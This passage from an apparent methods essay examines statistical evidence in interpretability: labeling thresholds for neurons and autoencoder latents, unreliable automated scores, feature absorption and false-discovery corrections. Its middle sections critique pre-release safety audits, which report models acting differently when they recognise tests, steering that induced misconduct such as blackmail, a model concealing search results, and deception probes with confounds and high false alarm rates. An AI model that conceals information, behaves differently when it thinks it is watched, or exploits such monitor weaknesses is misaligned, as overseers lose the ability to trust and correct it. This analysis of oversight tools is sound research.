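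An early convention for both thresholds came from image recognition. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues compared the activations of each unit in an image classifier with pixel-by-pixel annotations of objects, textures, colours and other concepts. They counted a unit as active wherever its activation was in the top 0.5% of its own values. They called it a detector for a concept if the IoU between its active regions and the regions annotated with that concept exceeded 0.04, according to the summary in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022).

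An IoU of 0.04 is a very low threshold. If a concept and a unit's active regions each cover 0.5% of the pictures, the unit can pass when only 7.7% of its active area shows the concept. That is about 15 times chance, so the association is probably real, but the label is wrong for the rest of the active area. The procedure also gives each unit whichever concept scores highest, as *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) explains, and the highest of many scores will tend to overstate how well the concept fits. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off as surprisingly low and points out that even the best units on display reached an IoU of only 0.30. Bau and colleagues maintain that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not their qualitative results. This supports their comparisons between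 networks more than it supports the label on any single unit.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to autoencoders for images. They match latents to human annotations and check the matches with pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in one attribute. They find that making the autoencoder larger can make the match worse.

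Researchers usually write labels from the strongest activations, which reveal few of a label's errors. In the invented example, the label would probably be correct for all of the top 20 activations, because precision is highest in that range. Those 20 also can't be used to estimate recall, since the latent fired on every one of them. Adding random texts barely helps, because only 1,200 of the 999,000 silent tokens are misses. A random sample of 100 silent tokens has an 89% chance of containing no misses.

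### High-scoring labels with many errors

In 2023, OpenAI published labels for about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote each label and then predicted, from the label alone, how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of test texts. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 labels drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence, and the team recorded whether the neuron's activation rose above zero. They also searched a large corpus for passages on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the label. They checked the test sentences by hand and removed the wrong or ambiguous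 ones.

On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fit their labels (recall, in the terms used above), and only 50% of the passages on which they fired fit the label (precision). The team swaps the two terms because it treats the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

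These labels could score so well because OpenAI's score used ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label gets a perfect score unless "2001" appears in one of the five random texts.

The error rates probably overstate the problem for sparse autoencoders, because single neurons are often polysemantic and a threshold of zero counts even the weakest activations. The test phrases were also short lists from a language model, so the 64% is not a rate for natural text. The team also trained a probe on 16 neurons with similar labels, which raised the F1 score (an average of precision and recall) from 0.56 to 0.73. Sixteen random neurons reached 0.69, so most of the gain did not depend on the labels.

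### What automated scores measure

Researchers now score the labels of latents in much the same way. In simulation, a language model uses the label to predict the latent's activation on every token, as GPT-4 did. In detection, it uses the label to pick out the texts on which the latent fires. In fuzzing, it judges whether marked tokens fit the label. Purity measures whether the texts with the highest activations are the ones that match the concept.

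In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how stable these scores are. They scored about 250 latents at a time in two language models, changed one step of the procedure in each experiment, and calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between latents. In Pythia-160M, when they redrew the example texts from the same corpus, that share was about zero for simulation and purity, 18% for detection and 35% for fuzzing. When they reworded the labels, it was higher for simulation (86%) and detection (82%) but lower for fuzzing (24%). For every score, these choices of procedure together mattered more than the type of autoencoder.

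Low shares are partly arithmetic, because if most latents are about equally easy to label, even modest noise will hide the differences between them. But a high score is still a poor reason to single out a latent. With a fresh draw of texts, the ten latents with the best simulation, detection or purity scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. Other tests of autoencoders are noisy too. Chanin audited the SAEBench suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommends abandoning two of its measures, including targeted probe perturbation, the test that had failed to separate a trained Pythia from a random one.

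Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that it is possible to pass some of these tests without knowing the label. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, stores fuzzing results for GPT-2. The site crops each active example around the token with the strongest activation, so the centre token is nearly always marked, while in inactive examples it almost never is. Across 500 random latents, the rule "answer yes if the centre token has a mark" was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive examples, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels.

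Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's software, and if the marks on inactive examples were in random places, the rule would score 88.0%. The language models also rarely followed the shortcut in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer, so there is little sign that they used it. The result is mainly a reason to report a label's score next to the best score possible without the label. Chen's own test on ordinary passages, cut at random points, is more encouraging. One scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when it saw the right labels and 0.01 when Chen shuffled them, so the labels carry some information, though not a great deal.

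Better negative examples would make all of these tests harder to pass. Suppose a latent fires only on French but has the label "Romance languages". A Spanish sentence will expose the error, but a random English text about football will not. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for such close negatives by similarity. They report that automatic labels tend to be too broad and that close negatives are better at proving them wrong. For each latent, the evaluation in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 texts on which that latent does not fire but another latent with a similar direction does. It also draws active examples from every quarter of the activation range, including the weakest.

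### Features that miss similar texts

A latent can fail to fire on a text that fits its label because the label is too broad or because the latent is unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured the latent's reliability without using the label. They gave a language model 15 texts on which a latent fires, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many made the latent fire.

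They sampled 10,000 latents from an autoencoder with a million latents, trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B. After they excluded latents that fired too rarely, or that stopped firing on shortened versions of their own examples, 2,061 remained. Of these, 1,347 had labels with an automated score of at least 0.9. Of those 1,347, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth.

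With ten texts per latent, some of the 82 may be due to chance. A latent that fires on 80% of similar texts has a 3% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten. Its chance of firing on two or fewer is below 1 in 10,000, so chance can't explain the 23. Poorly matched texts don't explain the failures either. Human raters, who did not know where each text came from, looked at 62 that had failed to trigger a latent. They judged 79% of these indistinguishable from the latent's own examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

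Average sensitivity was high, but it fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in autoencoders with a million. Both ranges cover only fairly common latents with simple triggers, because the exclusions removed half of the latents in the smaller autoencoders and nearly four-fifths in the larger ones.

Tian and colleagues also found that sensitivity was higher in autoencoders with more active latents per token. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found the reverse for the rarer latents of TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, those that fire on between 0.5% and 5% of tokens. When they paraphrased a text, these latents stayed active 64.5% of the time with k = 32, but only 49.7% with k = 128. A larger k keeps more latents, which moves the cut-off down the ranking to where scores are closer together and a slight change of wording can reorder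 them. Latents closest to the cut-off dropped out in 94.1% of cases, and those farthest from it in 0.6%. The two studies probably disagree because Tian and colleagues took most of their examples from the strongest activations, whereas the TopK study counted every latent that made the cut. Some of the dropouts may be correct, if the latent responds to a particular word that the paraphrase removed.

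*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) contains similar evidence from other models. In most Gemma autoencoders, many latents that stop firing between texts with consistent meanings have scores close to zero at the relevant noun. But in Mistral-7B, almost all of these latents have clearly negative scores, so a slightly lower threshold would not make them fire.

### Feature absorption

Some misses result from the way autoencoders learn. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines latents that seem to detect a word's first letter. One latent in Gemma-2-2B fires on most tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on "short". A latent specific to the word "short" fires instead.

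The penalty for using many latents causes absorption. Let u be the direction for "starts with S" and v the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. On the token "short", the model's activations contain u + v. An autoencoder with a separate latent for each direction needs both latents, with a total activity of 2. If the "short" latent's direction is instead an equal mixture of u and v, that latent can represent u + v alone, with an activity of √2 ≈ 1.41. Both versions rebuild the activations perfectly, but the merged one incurs a smaller penalty, provided that the "starts with S" latent stays off. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy network with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

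In Gemma, the "short" latent has only about a fifth of the main latent's alignment with "starts with S", but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating it hurt the model's spelling of the first letter far more than ablating any other latent. After the team removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore used the first-letter information even though the latent with the matching label did not fire.

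The team defines the absorption rate as a share of the tokens that a probe correctly identifies as starting with the letter. A token counts as absorbed if none of the main latents fires on it and a single other latent, aligned with the probe, has a clearly larger ablation effect than the rest. In a simplified example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the main latent fires on seven of ten cases and other latents cover the remaining three, so absorption is 30%. The original measure probably underestimates the problem, because it leaves out cases in which several latents absorb the feature together or the main latent fires weakly. It also fails beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already moved the spelling information to another token.

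Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, several hundred in all, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in sparse autoencoders, and low precision and high recall in denser ones. None matched an ordinary probe. So when a well-labelled latent does not fire, that is weak evidence that its concept is absent. *DECODE* (2026) points out that an absorbed feature looks coherent in isolation, so checking latents one at a time does not reveal the cases it misses. To find them, a researcher has to start from known cases of the concept, such as a list of words that begin with S, and look for those on which the latent fails to fire.

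## Features and probes read during safety audits

Wrongly labeling a feature "deception" does more harm than wrongly labeling one "French text". When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and pre-release tests. Since 2025, Anthropic's cards have included claims about features inside its Claude models. One such claim is that a feature for "holding back one's true thoughts" fired while a model left something out of an answer. Other researchers have trained probes to detect deception and fixed the false alarm rate in advance, but the cards include no such preset rate for the features discussed here.

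### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes what the company believes was the first audit of a frontier model's internal workings before release. The auditors worried that a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and the auditors wanted to know whether it also recognised tests without saying so.

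The auditors trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early checkpoint with the final model. For each of six sets of prompts, they listed the ten features whose average activation had risen most. Four of the sets contained scenarios that tempt the model into misconduct, such as blackmail. From those four lists, the auditors picked four features, labeled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". The fake-content feature ranked first in two lists, but the fiction feature appeared in only one, where it ranked seventh.

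The auditors evidently chose features by meaning as well as rank. A feature for sexual role-play appeared in three of the four lists, once in first place, but they did not pursue it. They had also replaced the automatic labels of the four chosen features with their own. Judging by the feature numbers, the autoencoder had more than a million features, and the ten largest changes among a million will nearly always look notable. The auditors used ordinary documents and random chat questions as controls. Activations hardly changed on the documents but changed a lot on the questions, mostly in features for chat formatting. The auditors reported no confidence intervals or p-values for the rankings.

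The auditors then tested whether such features affect behaviour. They added six more features, found by ad hoc methods, and four directions computed by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another (for example, "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario"). They steered the model against each of these 14 directions on 100 scenarios. The unsteered model mentioned being in a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Steering against any of the directions made such remarks less common, and steering against some of them led to misconduct, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Steering against ten random features at the same strength reduced the remarks less and led to no misconduct.

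The random features are the best control in this audit, because they make it less likely that any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. But there are only ten of them, so a feature that beats them all gets a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09, under the ranking formula from the tests on randomised networks. A sign test can also compare the steered model with the unsteered one. If eight scenarios change, all for the worse, the test gives p = 0.008, but a Bonferroni correction for 14 directions raises that to 0.11. Several directions had an effect, so the evidence from the whole set is stronger than that from the best one alone. The auditors also tuned the steering strength by hand to make the effects as visible as possible without garbling the text, and they found few or no effects in two other sets of scenarios.

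Steering does not establish that the features matter when nobody interferes with the model. To check whether they do, the auditors collected ten responses from the earlier snapshot to each of 100 prompts and measured how well the four original features predicted misconduct among responses that did not mention a test. The features performed slightly better than chance, which Anthropic calls "quite weak". Responses to the same prompt resemble one another, so the 1,000 responses provide less information than 1,000 independent observations would.

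The auditors found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed most. They say that this does not rule out strategic deception. Readers can't judge how reassuring the result is without knowing how often the auditors' method would find such a feature if it existed.

### Concealment in Claude Opus 4.5

While testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found a transcript in which the model searched the web for news about interpretability research. The testing software returned invented stories about Anthropic closing its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model left these stories out and wrote a cheerful summary of progress in the field.

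The auditors examined this transcript with an autoencoder of about 3 million features and reported four that were active. Two concerned prompt injections, which are instructions that someone hides in material the model will read. The other two were labeled "holding back one's true thoughts" and "fake explanations". The auditors concluded that the model took the search results to be a prompt injection, and that it "internally regarded" its silence about them as a form of concealment or deception.

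The evidence for the concealment part of that conclusion is much weaker than the card's wording suggests. Anthropic doesn't report how many other features were active, what activation level counted as active, or how often the "holding back" feature activates when a model isn't holding anything back. The auditors did monitor the four features on a random sample of training transcripts and found the same pattern in "a number of" them, but they don't say how many.

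Anthropic also tracked a feature labelled "fraud/deception", which often fired when someone asked the model to play a human character. In one example, the role-play was harmless practice for call-centre staff. In another, the feature fired on an instruction to write "empathetic, professional emails", before the prompt asked for anything misleading. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been checking whether the role-play was deceptive, but cannot rule out that the model regarded it as deceptive. The label may also be too narrow. Many of the texts that strongly activate the feature involve someone with a false identity, and the feature makes the word "disguise" more likely, so it may respond to assumed identities whether or not anyone is being deceived.

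### Claude Opus 4.6 and later models

For Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic improved how it selects features. The auditors first listed concepts of interest, including evaluation awareness, deception and distress, and used pairs of contrasting texts to find features for them. They then monitored these features on a fraction of the training transcripts and had a Claude model filter the transcripts that the features flagged. The auditors therefore chose the features before anyone read the flagged transcripts.

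One case from the same audit shows how a deception feature can be misread. A tool gave the model a wrong answer to a maths problem, 492 instead of 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features for bugs and deception were active, so the auditors suspected an intention to deceive. They traced which features had contributed to the answer and found that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this result outweighed the tool's output. The deception features fired after the model had written "491", so those activations can't have caused it to write the number. Anthropic concludes that the model made the substitution without intending to deceive, but afterwards recognised its report as misleading. The account doesn't compare this case with false statements that the model made innocently, which might activate the same features.

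| Claim | Contrast | Choice of features | Controls | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5: features for fake content grew more active | Early and final snapshots | 4, by meaning, from top-ten lists | Ordinary documents and chat questions | None stated |
| Sonnet 4.5: test awareness restrains misconduct | Steered and unsteered model | 10 features and 4 contrast directions | 10 random features | None stated |
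| Opus 4.5: the model regarded an omission as concealment | None | 4 reported out of about 3 million, after reading the transcript | Random training transcripts, without a count | None stated |
| Opus 4.5: role-play activates a fraud feature | None | 1, for reasons not given | None stated | None stated |
| Opus 4.6: the model recognised its report as misleading | None | Several; number searched not given | None stated | None stated |

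In the summary of the card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Anthropic writes that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". In that month's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, lists features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". According to that summary, the auditors found the features that mattered causally by using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would alter the output. To interpret "largely able to distinguish", a reader needs the error rate for tests that look like real use and the error rate for real use that looks like a test.

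### Reverse inference

Reverse inference is neuroscientists' term for inferring a mental state from an active brain region. Frightening pictures activate the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, but rewards and unfamiliar things activate it too, so someone whose amygdala is active may not be afraid. Reverse inference can therefore fail even when the brain activity is real, unlike the apparent activity in the dead salmon.

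Let A mean that the feature is active and D that the model is deceiving someone. An auditor who observes A wants to know P(D | A), the probability of deception given the activity. Bayes' theorem gives it as

P(D | A) = P(A | D) P(D) / [P(A | D) P(D) + P(A | not D) P(not D)].

An active deception feature is strong evidence of deception only if it fires much more often on deceptive transcripts than on honest ones. Suppose it fires on 90% of deceptive transcripts and 30% of honest ones, a ratio of 3. If half of the transcripts an auditor examines are deceptive, an active feature raises the probability of deception from 50% to 75%. If only 1 in 100 is deceptive, it raises the probability from 1% to about 3%.

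The cards give examples of deception features firing but don't report how often these features fire on transcripts where the model is honest. That rate could be substantial, because a deception feature may also respond to a story about a liar, a user trying to trick the model, or a prompt injection, which is an attempt to deceive the model.

### Features chosen after reading the transcript

The evidence is weaker still if the auditor uses a transcript to pick the features that are supposed to explain it. Suppose a long transcript activates 2,000 different features, and one feature in 1,000 has a label about hiding, faking or lying. On average, two such features will be active on a transcript in which nobody deceives anyone. If the features fire independently, about 86% of honest transcripts will have at least one.

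An auditor who already knows that the model left something out will notice the features that fit the omission and overlook the others. Because the auditor drew the hypothesis from the transcript, the same transcript can't independently test it.

New transcripts solve this if the auditor first chooses the features, their labels, the activation threshold and the rule for scoring a whole transcript. She then needs transcripts in which the model conceals something and similar ones in which it reports the same thing openly. Someone who can't see the activations should sort the transcripts into these two groups. The auditor can then estimate how often each feature fires in each group. The honest group has to be fairly large, because a feature that never fires on 30 honest transcripts could still have a false alarm rate of nearly 10%.

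In the invented ablation result, the score fell on 16 of 20 prompts. If the researcher had picked the feature as the best of 50 on those same prompts, the p-value of 0.012 would not be valid, because even if none of the 50 had any systematic effect, there would be a 26% chance that at least one would lower the score on 16 or more prompts (assuming independence). The p-value would be valid if she then tested the same feature on new prompts and the score again fell on 16 of 20.

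The auditors of Claude Opus 4.5 did part of the test by monitoring their four features on other training transcripts. To complete it, they would have needed to count how often the "holding back" feature fired both when the model silently ignored a prompt injection and when the model did not.

### Probes with a fixed false alarm rate

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) set the alarm threshold of a deception probe using ordinary conversations unrelated to deception. If the threshold is chosen so that only 1% of these conversations score above it, the false alarm rate is 1% by construction, at least for conversations of that kind.

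*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a logistic regression probe trained on simple factual statements, such as one about the size of the blue whale. Each statement appears once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. Training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe has to rely on the instruction's effect and not on whether the statement turns out to be true. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance, but it also fired on some completely honest responses.

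The method does not transfer reliably. Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma-2-9B, a much smaller model than the 70-billion-parameter Llama used in some later tests, and the probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten data sets. It reached 0.984 when the model was instructed to lie in a game, but only 0.374, worse than guessing, on questions that pressure a model to contradict facts it knows. The team also trained probes with instructions about particular kinds of deception. Choosing the best of these for each data set raised the average to 0.797, but the team chose them on the same data used for scoring. A single probe selected on separate examples reached only 0.721. Some of the difference may reflect a real benefit from specialised probes, which experiments on synthetic data support, but some is probably chance, because the team chose the best probes after seeing their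 scores.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found a likely reason for such failures. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions as a normal assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The probe separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well (AUROC 0.862). But the two sets of answers also followed different instructions. When the researchers placed both after the flat-earther's or other character's instruction, the AUROC fell to 0.438. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer obeyed it. The probe usually scored the obedient wrong answer as the more honest one, with an AUROC of 0.170. It seems to have learned, in large part, whether the model is following instructions.

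The researchers trained a new probe on examples in which instructions and truth conflict, and it scored 0.976 with the shared instruction. They designed the training data to remove the confounding factors they had identified, so the probe may still fail on others. Their definition of a lie is also debatable, because it includes any answer that contradicts the normal assistant's beliefs, even if the model is openly playing a flat-earther. A probe meant to detect an intention to deceive need not fire on such role-play.

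To measure how often a detector catches deception, researchers need transcripts in which they are confident that a model is trying to create a false belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that nearly all the available test data falls short of this. A model that role-plays may only be following its prompt, and a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may only be reacting to the name. A prompt can also change what the model seems to believe, in which case its false statement might be honest. False alarm rates are easier to measure because ordinary honest conversations are plentiful.

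### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a probe detects 95% of deceptive conversations, raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones, and monitors a model that deceives in one of every 1,000 conversations. Among 100,000 conversations, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. To make half of the alarms correct without detecting fewer cases, the developer would have to reduce the false alarm rate to just under 0.1%. Confirming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest conversations without a false alarm.

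In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on about 163,000 transcripts. In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. With its threshold set beforehand on data like the training data, a probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Its AUROC was 0.995, but that figure summarises performance over all possible thresholds, and a monitor for rare events has to work at the strictest ones.

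The table puts these rates into the same formula, on the generous assumption that they would hold in ordinary use, and adds an invented probe with a stricter threshold:

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Correct alarms if 1 in 1,000 is deceptive | Correct alarms if 1 in 20 is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (invented) | 1% | 8.7% | 83% |
| 94% (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | 3% | 3.0% | 62% |
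| 50% (invented) | 0.1% | 33% | 96% |

A false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per turn or per run. In *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents carry out errands in simulated email and shopping applications, runs averaged 16 turns. With a 1% false alarm rate per turn and independent errors, 15% of honest 16-turn runs would set off at least one alarm.

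### The auditors' case

An alarm that is right 9% of the time can still be very useful. A reviewer would have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen conversations to find one deceptive case, but only 11 or 12 flagged ones. False alarms at this stage add reading time, but nobody has to believe an alarm before checking it. Auditors can reasonably use features in the same way, to find transcripts and explanations they would not otherwise have considered.

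For example, in the case of the tool that returned 492, the deception features led the auditors to investigate, and they found a better explanation than the one they had suspected. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rise of the fake-content features led to the steering experiments. Anthropic then removed some kinds of training material that it suspected made models more alert to tests. In similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.5, steering increased misconduct only slightly and in few settings, but the two sets of experiments differed too much to compare directly.

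On this view, auditors can choose features informally, provided that the later test does not depend on the choice. For the invented news stories, they could give the model equally surprising search results, some with signs of tampering and some without, and count how often it reports each kind to the user. If the model leaves out only the results with signs of tampering, that supports the explanation based on prompt injections. The test would not settle whether the model represents its silence as concealment. The activations are the main evidence for that claim, so the auditors would still need to know how often the feature fires when nothing is concealed.

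## Choosing sentiment features among hundreds of candidates

A researcher can test every latent for an association with some property of the text and report those that pass, instead of picking features by their labels. Sentiment is a convenient property because large collections of film reviews labeled positive or negative already exist. But testing all 32,768 latents of an autoencoder will produce about 1,638 p-values below 0.05 even if no latent is related to sentiment (32,768 × 0.05). If 200 latents were related to it and the tests caught all of them, about 89% of the significant results would still be false positives.

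### Three corrections for many tests

The Bonferroni correction for m tests lowers the significance threshold from α to α/m, so each true null hypothesis has at most an α/m chance of producing a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is no greater than the sum of these chances, which is at most α. This holds no matter how the tests depend on one another.

The invented ablation result, in which the score fell on 16 of 20 prompts (p = 0.0118), passes a Bonferroni correction for up to four candidates. If the feature was one of 89, the threshold is 0.05/89 = 0.00056 and the result fails clearly; the score would have had to fall on at least 18 prompts (p = 0.0004). With 32,768 candidates, the threshold is 0.0000015, and even a fall on all 20 prompts would not be enough (p = 0.0000019). Adding one prompt would be enough in this extreme case if the score fell on all 21.

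A researcher who wants a long list of candidates for further study may prefer to control the false discovery rate (FDR) at some level q. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this in three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most kq/m.
3. Report the k features with the smallest p-values.

Suppose the researcher ablates ten features on 20 prompts each, and the score falls on 18, 17, 16, 15, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11 and 10 prompts, respectively. The table gives the cut-offs for the first six features at a level of 0.1. The last column is for the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, a stricter variant.

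| Rank | Falls out of 20 | p-value | Bonferroni | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.0004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.0026 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.0118 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.0414 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.0414 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| 6 | 14 | 0.1153 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.0205 |

Bonferroni selects two features and Benjamini-Hochberg selects five. The fourth feature misses its own cut-off, but Benjamini-Hochberg includes it because the fifth passes. With m tests, a threshold t lets through at most about mt false positives. At t = 0.0414, ten tests should produce about 0.41 false positives. Five features pass, so roughly 8% of those selected should be false positives. Benjamini-Hochberg chooses the most lenient threshold at which this estimate stays within q.

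Whether a feature passes therefore depends on the results for the others. The 16-of-20 result passes here because several other features also had low p-values. If the other nine had shown no effect, it would have ranked first, needed a p-value of 0.010 or less, and failed. This dependence is reasonable when the ten features are a natural set of candidates, but a researcher could abuse it by adding features that are certain to pass.

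In practice, the Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections may give similar lists of findings. *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (2026) compares eight groups of genes with 50 known gene sets. This requires 400 tests, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.000125. Switching to Benjamini-Hochberg would have added one finding.

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) note in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* that the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain sense. Tests on latents may not meet these conditions, for example in a TopK autoencoder, where latents compete for a fixed number of active slots. *Adjusting the Benjamini-Hochberg method for controlling the false discovery rate* (2021) says it is unknown whether the unadjusted procedure is valid for regressions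 with correlated variables.

The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure controls the FDR under any dependence between the tests. It divides every Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This sum is 2.93 for ten tests and about 11 for 32,768. The procedure selects only the first two features in the table. Methods based on e-values can also control the FDR under any dependence.

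### Knockoffs

These corrections start from one p-value per latent and don't screen out latents that pass only because they tend to fire alongside an informative one. A latent for the word "film" might correlate with sentiment only because it often fires with a latent for "superb". In *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, Barber and Candès (2014) proposed comparing each variable in a regression with a synthetic copy of itself. *Panning for Gold* (2016) extended this method to the Model-X setting, in which the researcher needs to know the joint distribution of the variables but not how the label depends on them.

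Applied to latents, the copies must meet two conditions. Swapping any of the latents with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the activations unchanged. And once the original activations are known, the copies must carry no further information about the label. The researcher then trains one classifier on the originals and copies together and computes

W = |weight on the latent| − |weight on its copy|.

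A large positive W is evidence that the latent carries information about the label that its copy does not. The null hypothesis is that a latent adds no information about the label once all the other latents are known. If that is true, the latent is no more useful to the classifier than its copy, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The negative values therefore show how large W can get by chance. If 11 latents have W at or below −0.2, there are probably about as many latents at or above 0.2 that add no information.

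The version called knockoff+ selects every latent with W ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest threshold t that satisfies

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

A short proof in *Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs via knockoff filters and multi-criteria trade-offs* (2026) explains why this controls the FDR. Suppose the procedure selects R latents, of which a are useless, while another b useless latents lie at or below −τ. The rule ensures that 1 + b ≤ qR, and so

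a/R ≤ q × a/(1 + b).

The signs of useless latents behave like independent coin flips, so the average of a/(1 + b) is at most 1. For example, with two useless latents beyond a fixed threshold, the four equally likely outcomes give 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 2, which average 0.75. The full proof needs more steps because τ depends on the data, but the bound is the same.

The extra 1 in the numerator also sets a minimum on the number of selections. Even if no latent lies on the negative side, the fraction is 1/R, so R must be at least 1/q. Knockoff+ therefore selects either no latents or at least 10 at q = 0.1, and either none or at least 20 at q = 0.05. If nine latents predict sentiment extremely well and the other 503 do nothing, knockoff+ at q = 0.1 can't report those nine alone. About half the time, the useless latent whose W is farthest from zero will be positive and bring the list to ten. Otherwise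 knockoff+ will almost always report nothing. The original knockoff rule omits the 1 and could report all nine, but Barber and Candès proved a weaker guarantee for it, with R + 1/q in place of R in the definition of the FDR. For nine selections at q = 0.1, that makes the denominator 19 instead of 9.

Knockoff+ therefore suits a search for a broad set of features, such as everything related to sentiment, but it is a poor choice for an auditor who expects to find one or two features for deception. Benjamini-Hochberg does not require a minimum number of selected features.

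### The 129 latents in Pythia-70M

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoff+ to a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents, trained on the fourth-layer output of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. Knockoff+ needs a reliable estimate of how the latents vary together, which requires more sentences than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation.

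This first cut ignored the sentiment labels, so it does not bias the later test. But it limits the conclusions to 1.6% of the latents and favours common ones. A latent that fires only on "dreadful" could be an excellent sign of a bad review and still have too low an average to be selected.

Enkhbayar built the copies with a Gaussian formula that adds random noise to a linear function of the original activations to reproduce their means and correlations. He then fitted a penalised logistic regression on all 1,024 columns and used its weights to compute W. At a target FDR of 0.1, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 latents (about 25%) passed.

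The rule requires (1 + N)/129 to be at most 0.1, so at most 11 latents had W at or below −0.158. If W is symmetric for useless latents, finding 129 latents on the positive side and at most 11 on the negative side is strong evidence that many of the 129 carry information about sentiment. Enkhbayar draws several further conclusions, most of which the method cannot support.

### An average over many lists

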